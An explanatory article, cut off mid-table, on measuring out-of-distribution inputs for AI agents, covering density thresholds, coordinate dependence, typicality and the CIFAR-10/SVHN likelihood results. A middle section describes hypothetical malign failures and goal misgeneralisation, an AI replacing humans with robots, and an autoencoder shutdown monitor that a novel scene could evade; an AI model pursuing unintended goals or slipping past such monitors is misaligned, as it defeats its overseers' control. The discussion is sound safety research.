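# Measuring out-of-distribution inputs for AI agents: low probability and its alternatives

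## What does "out of distribution" mean for an agent?

In machine learning, an input is out of distribution (OOD) when it does not come from the probability distribution that supplied the training data. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, so its performance on them is good evidence of how it will handle similar inputs but rather weak evidence of how it will handle anything else. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that the usual theoretical framework assumes training and test data come from the same distribution, but that this rarely holds in practice. For instance, a self-driving car may meet driving conditions that its training data lacked.

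The problem is more serious for an AI agent, a system that takes in observations and chooses actions to pursue a goal, because some actions can't be undone. Designers therefore want a measure, computed while the agent runs, that rises when the agent has left the conditions its training covered. The usual candidate is how improbable the input is. Whether that is the right measure depends on what "out of distribution" should mean, and researchers use the phrase in several incompatible ways.

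### Distributions, density, support and surprisal

The training distribution is the probability distribution that produced the training inputs or, for an agent, the training episodes (complete runs from start to finish). Researchers only have a sample from it, called the training set. If a camera above a hospital door takes one picture a day for a year, the training set is those 365 pictures, and the training distribution also covers pictures the camera could have taken but didn't.

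When the possible outcomes are countable, each has a probability, such as 1/6 for rolling a six on a fair die. But the probability that a person is exactly 170 cm tall, to infinitely many decimals, is zero, so for continuous quantities statisticians use density, which is probability per unit of volume (here, per unit of length). If heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the density at the centre is about 0.057 per centimetre, so a band one centimetre wide there holds roughly 5.7% of people. In metres, the same density is 5.7 per metre. A density, unlike a probability, can therefore exceed 1, and its value depends on the units. An image is a long list of brightness values, so its density is defined in a space with one dimension for each value. Researchers usually call the density estimated by a trained model the likelihood.

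The support is the set of inputs that the distribution can produce at all. A die's support is the faces one to six, and a seven lies outside it. Supports can have holes: if a machine only ever runs below 10 degrees or above 20, then 15 degrees is outside the support although data lies on both sides. Combinations leave holes too. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of image generators, uses the term "compositionally out-of-distribution" for a combination that the training set lacks although each part occurs there in some other combination, as when the training images contain red cubes and blue spheres and never a blue cube. (Strictly, that is a gap in the training set. A finite sample cannot show whether blue cubes were impossible or just rare.)

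Surprisal is the negative logarithm of an input's probability or density, −ln p(x), so less probable inputs have higher surprisal. With the natural logarithm, it is measured in nats. Rolling a six on a fair die has a surprisal of ln 6, about 1.8 nats, and a one-in-a-million event has about 13.8. Surprisals of independent events add up, which makes them convenient for long sequences. Surprisal is negative where a density exceeds 1, but this is harmless because only comparisons matter.

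### Inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

Distributional shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution the system encounters in use. Let x be the input and y the outcome the system should predict. For a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays, x is the X-ray and y is whether the patient has pneumonia. Their joint distribution is P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x), where P(x) is how often each input occurs and P(y|x) is how likely each outcome is given that input. Either factor can differ between training and use.

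A shift in inputs, commonly called covariate shift, changes P(x) but not P(y|x). If a hospital buys a scanner with harsher contrast, the pictures look different, but any given picture still implies the same diagnosis. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) defines one of two kinds of OOD sample by these two conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of added noise, a change from handwriting to type, and a change from photographs to cartoons.

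A shift in outcomes changes P(y), as when a larger share of patients have pneumonia in winter. The extreme case is an outcome for which the model has no label, such as an airplane shown to a classifier whose only labels are cat and dog. Researchers call this semantic shift. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) writes it as a changed label distribution, P(Y) ≠ P′(Y).

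When the relation between x and y shifts, P(y|x) changes. Suppose the model predicts from X-rays whether antibiotics will help, and a new virus begins to cause the lung shadows that bacteria used to cause. The X-rays may look like the old ones, but the right answer is different.

In practice, these kinds of shift overlap. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, about 47% of patients with a shadow have it. If an epidemic raises the share to four in ten, that figure rises to 84%, and shadows appear in 38% of X-rays, up from 17%. The epidemic directly changed only P(y), but P(x) and P(y|x) changed as a result. The names are best taken as describing where a change starts. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes artificial datasets built on this idea, in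 which a causal diagram contains an "environment" variable whose arrows to the inputs and the outcome produce the shift.

### "A different distribution" as a definition

Li and colleagues define OOD detection as identifying points that come from a different distribution than the training examples. They distinguish it from outlier detection, since an outlier may be a rare draw from the training distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely known benchmark, instead uses a formal definition that concerns samples whose density under the reference distribution is arbitrarily small. A sample can have low density without coming from a different distribution, and vice versa. For example, an X-ray of a patient whose heart is on the right side is a rare draw from the hospital's own distribution, which hasn't shifted. An unremarkable X-ray from another hospital comes from a different distribution but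 may have ordinary density under the first. In language research, according to *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples* (2023), some authors apply the term to separate datasets for the same task, while others apply it to subsets of a single dataset.

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise "difference-in-distribution" as a standard definition. They worry that, because the term is ambiguous, people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

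An agent has to judge individual inputs, but the definition describes a difference between their sources. A loaded die that always lands on six has a different distribution from a fair die, yet a fair die could have produced any single one of its throws. The definition also sets no minimum size for the difference. Monday's patients and Tuesday's patients never have exactly the same distribution, so on a literal reading nearly everything a deployed system receives is out of distribution.

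In place of the single definition, Farquhar and Gal distinguish four kinds of OOD data. Familiar test data fits their names more or less well:

- Transformed distributions: someone takes ordinary inputs and alters them, for example by adding noise or blur.
- Related distributions: similar data from another source, such as scans from another hospital's machine, lane markings in another city, or speech in another accent.
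- Complement distributions: whatever the training classes leave out, like the airplane among the cats and dogs.
- Synthetic distributions: inputs that exist only because someone generated them.

These categories can overlap. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images for research on OOD detection, includes 25 types of synthetic test input with 500 samples each. One type consists of ordinary images with their colour channels shuffled, which could also count as a transformation. *ICONIC-444* grades its other test images as near, far and extreme. The extreme ones come from general collections of objects, places, plants and textures unrelated to the dataset's own classes, which include almonds and wheat. Rejecting a landscape photograph does not show that a detector would reject an unfamiliar kernel among the wheat, and this is the sort of limited success that Farquhar and Gal have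 in mind.

All four names classify data by its relation to the training data, not by what people want from the system. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, accounts for what people want by introducing a task, which it defines first as the true relation P(Y|X = x) and then, alternatively, as the factor that matters to us. Under the second definition, humans always set the task, and it is not inherent in the data. An input can then be unlike the training data and still belong to the task. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports an experiment that looked for outliers among a classifier's internal vectors and found some data that was "in-task" but not in-distribution. The paper looks for a geometric property of those vectors that would explain the difference but does not find one.

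### What changes when the system acts

Nearly all of this vocabulary comes from work on classifiers, which receive a picture, return a label and have no influence on the next picture. An agent's actions can influence its later inputs. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, defines agents roughly as systems that would have a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently.

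Write o for observations, a for actions and π for the policy. The probability of a short history is then

P(o₁) · π(a₁|o₁) · P(o₂|o₁, a₁) · π(a₂|o₁, a₁, o₂) · …

The policy is one of the factors, so changing it changes the distribution even if the world stays the same. If a cleaning robot that kept to the walls in training starts crossing the middle of the room, it gets new camera images even though the furniture hasn't moved. Errors can compound in the same way, because a small mistake puts the robot somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where it makes a larger one. The organisers of the 2022 workshop on distribution shifts at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, listed feedback loops between models and data among the shifts that a fixed split into training and test data leaves out.

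We also have to choose whether an agent's input is a single observation, the state of the world at one moment, or the whole history so far, because the choice can change whether the input counts as out of distribution. Suppose the robot finds a certain door closed on one visit in ten, independently each time. Finding it closed once has a surprisal of 2.3 nats. Finding it closed ten times in a row has a surprisal of 23 nats, while an average run of ten visits has about 3. Each observation in that run is ordinary, but the whole run has a probability of one in ten billion, perhaps because someone has locked the door for good.

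An agent's observation is what its sensors detect of the state, which is how things are. Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, sort the situations outside an agent's design into three categories, only one of which involves unusual values. They reserve "out of distribution" for that category, as when a self-driving car that trained on roads with limits below 100 mph gets an order to drive much faster. The car's features still fit the situation, but their combination lies outside past experience. In "out of designed-feature scope", the observations contain what the agent needs, but the agent has no suitable feature for it, as when a lane-following system never exposed to snow drives on a snowy road. In "out of observation", the observations lack what the agent needs. For example, a vehicle near an active volcano has sensors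 that cannot distinguish lava from rock, so it plans to steer around lava exactly as it would around rock.

The lava case is difficult for any measure because two states that produce the same observation also get the same score, if the score is computed from that observation alone. A longer history may separate them, since lava moves and rock does not, but only if the sensors detect the movement and the vehicle has time to wait, which it often doesn't. Learning from repeated accidents is not a solution either, because Wray and colleagues require an agent to cope with environments where a single failure can destroy it and with changes it cannot reverse.

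Lava matters because of what it does to the vehicle. Utility is a number that scores how good an outcome is. A feature of the world is a utility-relevant variable if changing it, while holding the action and the rest of the world fixed, would change the utility of some action the agent might take. The agent need not observe the variable directly. Whether the dark mass ahead is molten is utility-relevant, but its exact shade of grey is not. Training data can represent such variables badly even when it leaves no region out entirely. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on interpretable prediction models, describes sampling that covers the whole domain but contains too few cases from some regions relative to their importance. A variable can also stop applying altogether, which the AI safety writer Stuart Armstrong calls model splintering.

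### The care robot

For example, a robot might bring medicine to a patient in a care home. Each morning it sets a cup of tablets on her bedside table and logs a delivery. Its utility depends on the patient taking the medicine, which it does not observe directly. It has a camera, and in its training episodes the patient was almost always in the room, so a cup on the table reliably indicated that she would take the tablets.

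One weekend the staff repaint the walls from white to dark green. The patient is still in bed and still takes her tablets. Nearly every wall pixel in the robot's images will now be different, and no training image had green walls. By the test above, wall colour is not utility-relevant, because a delivery to the patient is worth the same in a green room as in a white one. The paint could still do damage indirectly. If the robot's vision relied on pale walls to locate the table, the robot might now miss the table and drop the cup.

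In another case, the walls are still white, but an ambulance took the patient to hospital during the night and nobody told the robot. The lamp is on, the table is in its place, and the blanket lies in a heap, much as it did on mornings when she was asleep under it. The camera image closely resembles hundreds of images from training. The robot sets down the cup, logs a delivery and leaves, although no one is there to take the tablets.

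Both mornings differ from training. Which of them should a good measure flag?

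## Why use low probability as the test?

The reason to use low probability as the test is that an agent with a good training record may still do badly in situations that hardly ever came up in training. If it does well on average over its training episodes, it must do fairly well in any situation that made up a large share of them, but failures in rare situations barely move the average. The test still seems to get the two mornings in the care home the wrong way round, since it would stop the robot for the green paint and probably let it carry on in the empty room.

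### What a good average guarantees

Loss is a number for how badly the agent did, here 0 for a perfect episode and 1 for a complete failure. Let e be the average loss over the training distribution. Take any region, meaning any set of situations, and let p be its training probability. Then

e = p · (average loss inside the region) + (1 − p) · (average loss outside it).

The last term can't be negative, so the average loss inside the region is at most e/p.

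Suppose the robot works 10,000 mornings and fails on 10 of them, so e = 0.001. It rained on 1,000 of those mornings, so p = 0.1. At worst, all 10 failures happened on rainy mornings, so the bound on the failure rate in rain is 10/1,000, or 0.01. A fire alarm was ringing on 5 mornings, so p = 0.0005 and the bound is 2. Loss never exceeds 1, so this bound rules out nothing, and the robot could have failed on all five mornings. The bound is uninformative whenever p is no larger than e, which for e = 0.001 means any region with a surprisal of about 6.9 nats or more.

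Rare regions also have little influence on what the agent learns when training works by lowering the average loss. Eliminating every failure during fire alarms would lower that average by at most 0.0005.

More data lowers the bound only slowly. If each episode either succeeds or fails, then n successes without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To get the bound for fire-alarm mornings down to 0.01, e has to be 0.000005, which takes about 600,000 faultless mornings. Staging 300 faultless fire alarms would give the same assurance, but designers would have to think of fire alarms first, and they want a test for situations nobody thought of.

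The bound applies to regions of inputs, not single inputs. Any exact camera image, however ordinary, has a training probability of practically zero, so e/p is useless for it. Each image also belongs to many regions. The green-walled morning belongs to "mornings with green walls", whose training probability was close to zero, and to "mornings when the patient is in bed", whose probability was close to one. The bound for the larger region is strong, but it only limits an average over that region, and the remaining failures could all be on the green mornings.

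It also covers only the loss that the designers measured. If they counted a morning as a success whenever a cup stood on the table, e could be tiny even if nobody swallowed the tablets on the most common kind of morning.

### Turning the idea into a test

Nobody can list every region in advance, so in practice designers look at the density around each input instead. The idea is an old one in engineering. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, investigated how the reliability of a neural network's outputs relates to the novelty of its inputs, and demonstrated a numerical measure of novelty on a system that monitors oil flow in pipelines. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, credit Bishop with the rule that an input is ordinary if its density exceeds a threshold. In use, the procedure is as follows:

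1. Fit a density model to the training inputs.
2. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate. Compute the density of some ordinary inputs that the model did not train on, and set the threshold λ so that this share of them falls below it.
3. While the agent runs, compute the density of each new input and flag the input if the result is below λ.

If the bell curve of heights from earlier, with a standard deviation of 7 cm, is centred on 170 cm, then λ is about 0.0083 per centimetre for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The density is less than λ for heights under 156.3 cm or over 183.7 cm, so the test flags people outside those limits. Equivalently, it flags heights with a surprisal above 4.8 nats, compared with about 2.9 for a person of exactly average height.

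An acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how often the agent runs the test. At a rate of 1%, a robot that checks one image each morning raises three or four false alarms a year on average. A robot that checks ten images a second would raise one every ten seconds, so its designers would have to set a far lower rate or combine many images into one decision.

*A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (Roberts and Tarassenko, 1994) uses a Gaussian mixture, a density model that sums several bell curves. The method adds curves as it learns the normal states of a system. It then screens new data with the same threshold used during training, so the designer has fewer numbers to pick by hand. Roberts and Tarassenko applied it to detecting epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

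Much of the appeal of a low-probability test is that a designer can build it entirely from ordinary data, with no examples of the inputs it should catch. This is a large advantage over a classifier that needs labelled examples of such inputs, because an agent may meet conditions nobody has foreseen.

### When low density is the best thing to flag

Choosing a false-alarm rate doesn't determine which inputs to flag. Le Lan and Dinh point out that for any given rate there are infinitely many ways to divide the inputs into ordinary and anomalous. In the height example, a test could flag the 5% of people in the two tails, or the 5% in a band 0.9 cm wide around the average. We need a reason to prefer the tails, even if the choice seems obvious.

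One reason is that the tails cover more of the instrument's range than the middle band does. Suppose OOD inputs are spread evenly over that range, say from 100 to 240 cm. A test's detection rate is then the share of the range it flags. The tail test flags all but 27 cm, so it catches about 80% of OOD inputs. The middle-band test catches 0.6%, with the same number of false alarms.

The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. If OOD inputs are spread evenly over a box, the detection rate is the flagged volume divided by the volume of the box, and the false-alarm rate is the training probability of the flagged region. The best test therefore flags as much volume as possible for a fixed amount of training probability. Density is probability per unit of volume, so the test should flag the points with the lowest density. Suppose a test flags a small patch with density 0.02 but not a patch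 of the same size with density 0.01. Swapping the two keeps the detection rate the same and lowers the false-alarm rate, so the test can flag more volume elsewhere. When no such swap remains, every flagged point has a density no higher than that of any unflagged point, which is the threshold rule. If OOD inputs are evenly spread, then, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects more of them.

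Flagging low-probability inputs is a special case of the test given by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. Let p(x) be the training density and q(x) the density of the OOD inputs. For a given false-alarm rate, the most powerful test flags the inputs with the largest ratio q(x)/p(x). If q is constant, these are the inputs with the smallest p(x).

An even spread also restores a guarantee about loss, provided that the average loss at each input is the same as in training and q never exceeds some number c. Every unflagged input has a training density of at least λ, so unflagged inputs turn up at most c/λ times as often as in training and contribute at most (c/λ) · e to the average loss. In the heights example, c is 1/140 (about 0.0071), which is below λ, so the OOD inputs that the test misses add less than e. Probably the best argument for the threshold is that, when new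 inputs are spread thinly, it catches as many as possible and the ones it misses add little to the average loss.

Both results depend on the OOD inputs being scattered. Suppose the height gauge jams and reports 170 cm for everyone. The tail test never flags these readings, which is worse than flagging 5% at random, while the middle-band test flags them all. Because all the new inputs sit at one point, no finite c exists and the guarantee about loss no longer holds. A designer who assumes nothing about q cannot guarantee any detection rate, because the OOD inputs may all fall where the training density is highest.

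New inputs probably aren't evenly spread in practice. For camera images, drawing every pixel's brightness evenly and independently gives television static, which a robot in a care home is unlikely to see. The new conditions that agents meet have causes, such as a jammed sensor, fresh paint or a different machine, and tend to produce inputs similar to one another. Whether inputs are evenly spread also depends on the chosen coordinates. For example, cubes with evenly spread side lengths don't have evenly spread volumes. An even spread is a reasonable default assumption for someone who knows nothing about what may go wrong, but it is still an assumption about which inputs will occur.

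### Competence and goals outside the training distribution

An agent's designers care about how it fails as well as how often. In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which a system performs poorly because it doesn't know how to handle a novel situation, from malign failures, in which it remains competent but pursues an unintended goal. He finds malign failures far more worrying, and he argued that training limits their possible sources.

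His argument is based on gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which makes many small adjustments that each reduce the loss. Only these adjustments make the network intelligent, so a part that never does anything on the training distribution cannot become intelligent. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it must use parts of the network that also run in training but behave badly under some conditions. This gives researchers some hope of finding those parts by studying the model on its training data, without having to imagine every possible situation.

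In a later online discussion, someone rephrased this as the conjecture that, if the training loss is a good one, any situation strange enough to make the agent abandon its intended goal will also stop it from acting intelligently. The main risk from a low-probability input would then be clumsiness. But the same person noted that a network could contain components that are very good at particular tasks, and that a situation could be new to the agent as a whole but familiar to those components. For example, an agent fighting in an army might defect to the other side and keep its fighting skills.

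One participant rejected the conjecture outright, arguing that machinery can keep doing in deployment what it did in training without aiming at the same goal. Another doubted that the abstractions that keep an agent aligned will last as long outside the training data as the ones its capabilities rely on. Experiments support these objections by demonstrating goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent out of distribution keeps the capabilities it had in training but pursues a goal other than the training reward.

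Christiano's own claim still holds, because it is narrower. When a reader thought he was assuming that AI systems generalise poorly, he replied that he wasn't. His argument supports asking what machinery the system is using, and an input's probability is only a rough guide to that. A system can process a very improbable input entirely with well-exercised machinery, which will then handle the input competently in pursuit of whatever goal that machinery acquired.

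### Penalising improbable situations

An agent influences its own inputs, so designers can use probability to steer it as well as to stop it. Stuart Armstrong suggests building probability into the reward, the score that the agent tries to maximise. He worries that a learned reward does not depend on any feature that was present throughout training. If designers train an AI to tell happy humans from sad ones, all the examples are human, so nothing in the reward favours keeping people human. The AI might then replace them with humanoid robots.

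Armstrong's remedy uses the quantity log Q(e), where e now stands for a situation and Q(e) for its probability under the agent's model of the training environment. This is surprisal with the sign reversed, so it is close to zero for common situations and strongly negative for rare ones. One of his options is to add it to the training reward with a weight α:

new reward = training reward + α · log Q(e).

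Say a delivery is worth 1 and α is 0.1. In a situation with probability 0.9, the penalty is about 0.01. In a one-in-a-million situation, it is about 1.4, which is more than the delivery is worth, so the agent does better to avoid such situations. A situation with probability zero gets an infinite penalty, so Armstrong suggests setting a lower bound on the term and grouping similar situations together.

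Armstrong also gives a version that multiplies log Q(e) by the gap between the highest possible training reward and the reward obtained. Unlike the sum, this version has no penalty when the agent gets the highest training reward, however improbable the situation, because the gap is zero. If the humanoid robots score as perfectly happy humans, the penalty disappears in the very case where Armstrong wanted it.

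Armstrong himself thinks the term is almost certainly too restrictive to be useful. If time is one of the features, every moment after the training period is improbable, so the AI incurs a penalty whatever it does. If all the humans in the training set happen to share some feature, the AI will penalise humans who lack it. In the care home, the penalty would give the robot a reason to make the walls white again.

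A low-probability test treats every constant feature of the training data alike, whether or not it matters. Armstrong describes an automated taxi that learns from recorded trips in which all the passengers survived and the car was always yellow. Nothing in the recordings shows that survival matters more than the car being yellow. To fix this, he suggests that designers add examples, such as robots alongside the humans, so that the reward reflects the difference. They can also specify features that may vary without penalty, such as the date. Both fixes require someone to supply knowledge of what matters, because the probabilities don't contain it.

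### Stopping a factory robot

A participant in the discussion of Christiano's argument proposed a simpler approach, shutting the agent down whenever it leaves the training distribution. The proposal uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. An autoencoder trained on ordinary inputs should reconstruct similar ones well. If the part it can't compress exceeds a threshold, the agent stops. This test is related to probability because an ideal compression scheme gives shorter codes to more probable inputs, but an actual autoencoder's reconstruction error only roughly approximates surprisal.

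The example was an Atlas, a humanoid robot, working in a factory. It drops a part and, while trying to retrieve it, opens the emergency exit. Daylight, open sky and buildings fill its camera. An autoencoder that has only learned factory scenes leaves a huge residual, and a lower-level controller brings the robot to a controlled stop. This is the probability test at its best: the new scene looks nothing like the old ones, the designers didn't have to foresee the open door, and standing still is safe. (For a car on a motorway it might not be.)

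Another participant replied with a case in which the factory's managers install a new machine that has its own AI features. The robot never trained alongside another AI, so it may now pursue the wrong goal. But the machine may look and behave enough like what the autoencoder has learned that the autoencoder compresses the scene well, and the robot keeps working. Even if the code is so short that the training data covers every possible code, the autoencoder may compress the new scene easily but give it a code that means something other than what the designers would have wanted.

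The first participant then suggested that the robot also predict its next inputs and stop when the accumulated prediction error becomes unusually high. This check would detect the new machine only if the machine moved in ways the robot failed to predict.

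## Does low density mark strange inputs?

Low density is an unreliable sign of strangeness, even for a designer who wants to catch every strange input, whether or not it matters to the agent. The best-known evidence is an experiment in which image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those. Researchers disagree about whether the problem lies in those models or in density itself. But part of the case against density holds even when the designer knows the training distribution exactly, so it doesn't depend on experiments.

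### The same input in different coordinates

Suppose the brightness x of a pixel, as stored in an image file, takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often. Its density is 1 everywhere, so a density test ranks no brightness as stranger than another. Image files usually store something close to the square root of the light's intensity, so a designer might use the intensity itself, z = x², instead. The tenth of all pixels with x below 0.1 then lie between z = 0 and z = 0.01, where the average density is 0.1/0.01 = 10. The density of z at a single point is 1/(2x), which falls from 50 at x = 0.01 to 0.5 at x = 1, so the same test now ranks brighter pixels as stranger.

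With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test on z flags the brightest pixels, those with x above 0.95. Photographers often measure brightness in stops, a logarithmic scale. The density on that scale is proportional to x, so a test with the same false-alarm rate flags the darkest pixels, those with x below 0.05. The two tests have no flagged pixels in common, even though both use the true density and are applied to the same pixels.

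The general rule is the change-of-variables formula,

density of f(x) = density of x ÷ |f′(x)|,

where f is an invertible change of coordinates and |f′(x)| is how much it stretches the scale near x. When x has many dimensions, the divisor is the factor by which f enlarges a small volume around x. Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together.

Le Lan and Dinh use this formula to criticise density tests that have a perfect density model. They point out that encrypting cat and dog pictures doesn't change the correct labels, because the encrypted files contain the same information. They argue that anomaly detection should work this way too, since an image only records an event, and whether the event was anomalous can't depend on the file format. Their principle is that, given unlimited data and a model able to learn anything, an anomaly detector's results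 should not change under any continuous, invertible change of representation. Density tests break this principle, as the two photographic scales show.

In some coordinates, a density test can't distinguish between inputs. If we replace each person's height with its percentile, 170 cm becomes 0.5 and 190 cm becomes 0.998. Percentiles are evenly spread by construction, so every height now has density 1, and any threshold flags either everyone or no one. With several measurements, we replace the first with its percentile, then the second with its percentile among cases with the same first value, and so on. This method, the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement, turns almost any distribution into a uniform one without losing information. The value 0.998 still looks extreme, but only because we know that the ends of a percentile scale stand for unusual heights, and the density doesn't contain that knowledge.

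Le Lan and Dinh prove two stronger results. First, for almost any ranking of the inputs from most to least ordinary, there is a change to a single coordinate that makes the densities follow it. Second, fixing the shape of the distribution doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation. In two or more dimensions, a suitable map leaves a Gaussian distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier. This is a problem for methods that learn to map data to a standard Gaussian and then look for outliers there.

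Le Lan and Dinh grant that designers rarely choose such contrived coordinates on purpose, but point out that the usual coordinates result from choices made for other reasons, such as how a manufacturer tuned the sensor or how someone shrank the pictures. They also built an example image in ordinary pixel values. Nearly all its pixels are close to black, and about one in a thousand is white. The white pixels look unusual to a viewer. But the blacks range over ten brightness levels in each of three colour channels, a volume 1,000 times that of the whites, so both have a density of about 0.001. The only pixels with a lower density, 0.0001, are a dark grey that is close to black, so a density test flags them.

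Relabelling countable outcomes doesn't change their probabilities, but dividing them more finely does. Li and colleagues describe a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the animals are dogs and all breeds within a species are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times less probable than each cat breed. A model of breeds then scores every dog as 4.6 nats stranger than every cat. But for a designer who wants to detect things that are neither cats nor dogs, only the probabilities of the two species matter, and both are one half. Le Lan and Dinh note that text has the same problem, because its probabilities depend on how a program splits it into units.

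A ratio of two densities, as in the Neyman–Pearson test, doesn't depend on the coordinates, because changing them multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But the designer then has to supply the second density.

### The densest point is not a typical one

A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions produces lists of 1,000 independent numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At distance r from the centre, the logarithm of its density is a constant minus r²/2. The squares of the numbers average 1, so their sum, r², is usually close to 1,000, and r is close to 31.6. The log density at the centre is therefore about 500 nats higher than at a typical sample, which makes the density roughly 10²¹⁷ times higher. Yet practically every sample has a radius between 28 and 35, far from the centre.

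Samples from a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian lie far from its point of highest density because there is much more volume farther out. The volume of a thin shell of radius r is proportional to r⁹⁹⁹, so doubling the radius multiplies it by more than 10³⁰⁰. As r increases, the gain in volume outweighs the loss of density until r reaches about 31.6. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample from the distribution resembles it.

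Probabilities behave the same way over long sequences. The care robot finds the door closed on one visit in ten, so the most probable history of 1,000 visits is the one in which the door is open every time. That history has a surprisal of 105 nats, compared with about 325 for an average history, so a low-probability test rates it as the least strange history possible. But its probability is only about 10⁻⁴⁶, and anyone who saw it would conclude that the door no longer shuts.

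The typical set consists of the inputs whose surprisal is close to the average surprisal H, also known as the entropy:

|−ln p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small margin. For the Gaussian above, H is about 1,419 nats and surprisal varies around it with a standard deviation of 22, so the typical set is a thin shell. The centre has a surprisal of 919 nats and is far outside the set because it is too probable.

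A typicality test flags surprisal that is unusual in either direction. The version by Nalisnick and colleagues judges a batch of M inputs at a time:

1. Estimate H by averaging the model's surprisal over the training set.
2. Draw many random batches from ordinary data that the model did not train on, and record how far each batch's average surprisal is from H. Set the threshold so that 99% of these distances fall below it.
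3. Flag a new batch if its average is further from H than the threshold.

The test would flag both the grey image and the door that never closes. But it is built from densities, so it also depends on the choice of coordinates. If the designer has converted everything to percentiles, H and the surprisal of every input are 0, so the test never flags anything.

Typicality also requires choosing which feature should be typical. Li and colleagues ask why, for a Gaussian, it should be distance from the centre. The average of the 1,000 coordinates also varies little, staying close to 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.03, and by that measure the centre is perfectly typical. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 has a typical radius of 31.6, so it passes the surprisal test, but its average is more than 30 standard deviations too high. The designer has to choose the feature based on which departures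 they want to detect, because the distribution doesn't determine it.

### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues designed their typicality test to address a result that much of the same team had reported a year earlier. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of things like frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They then computed the likelihood of pictures from SVHN, a collection of street photographs of house numbers. They expected the house numbers to get lower likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

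Surprisal here is given in bits per dimension, which is an image's total surprisal divided by its 3,072 colour values. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Over a whole image, surprisal was therefore about 3,300 bits, or 2,300 nats, lower for the house numbers. The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so the difference in averages was not due to a few outliers.

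The same thing happened with other pairs of datasets. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing, and one trained on celebrity faces gave higher likelihoods to house numbers. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. Two other kinds of image model showed the pattern too. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference, and the gap was there throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihoods of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Yet samples from the model trained on CIFAR-10 never resembled house numbers.

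Researchers often score such tests by AUROC, the chance that a test rates a random OOD input as stranger than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports a replication in which surprisal scored 0.083 on this task, meaning that it rated the ordinary photograph as the stranger image more than nine times in ten.

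### Why simple images score high

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result by variance. House numbers have roughly the same average colours as the photographs but vary less around them, so in their phrase SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Lower variance can raise density. In the Gaussian, for example, multiplying every coordinate of a typical sample by 0.9 moves it closer to the centre and raises its log density by about 95 nats. For a simplified version of Glow, the team derived an approximate formula that gives the house numbers higher likelihoods than the photographs, whatever values training gives the model's parameters. When they reduced the variance of images by fading them towards grey, the likelihoods rose, as the formula predicts. They acknowledge that the approximation is crude, because it treats the log density as a simple curve around a single point.

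Serrà and colleagues instead looked at image complexity. They computed likelihoods for 12 datasets and found that flat colours had the highest and random noise the lowest. To vary complexity alone, they averaged the pixels of noise images over larger and larger blocks, until each image was one flat colour. The likelihood rose at every step. They also measured each image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and likelihood was −0.9 or stronger. File size alone, with no model of CIFAR-10, was about as bad at detecting house numbers as the model's likelihood was.

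Their correction subtracts the compressed size, in bits per dimension, from the surprisal. This amounts to taking a density ratio, because a compression program implicitly gives each image a probability of 2 to the power of minus its file length in bits. A flat image has a high likelihood under the trained model, but it compresses to such a short file that the compression program gives it an even higher probability, so the corrected score marks it as strange.

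The table gives AUROCs that Serrà and colleagues report for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The two-sided test is a simple typicality test for single images, which measures how far an image's log-likelihood is from the average. CIFAR-100 contains photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but its categories are different and sometimes overlap with CIFAR-10's.

| Score | House numbers | Celebrity faces | Traffic signs | CIFAR-100 |
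|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.083 | 0.621 | 0.609 | 0.582 |
| File size alone | 0.077 | 0.414 | 0.356 | 0.483 |
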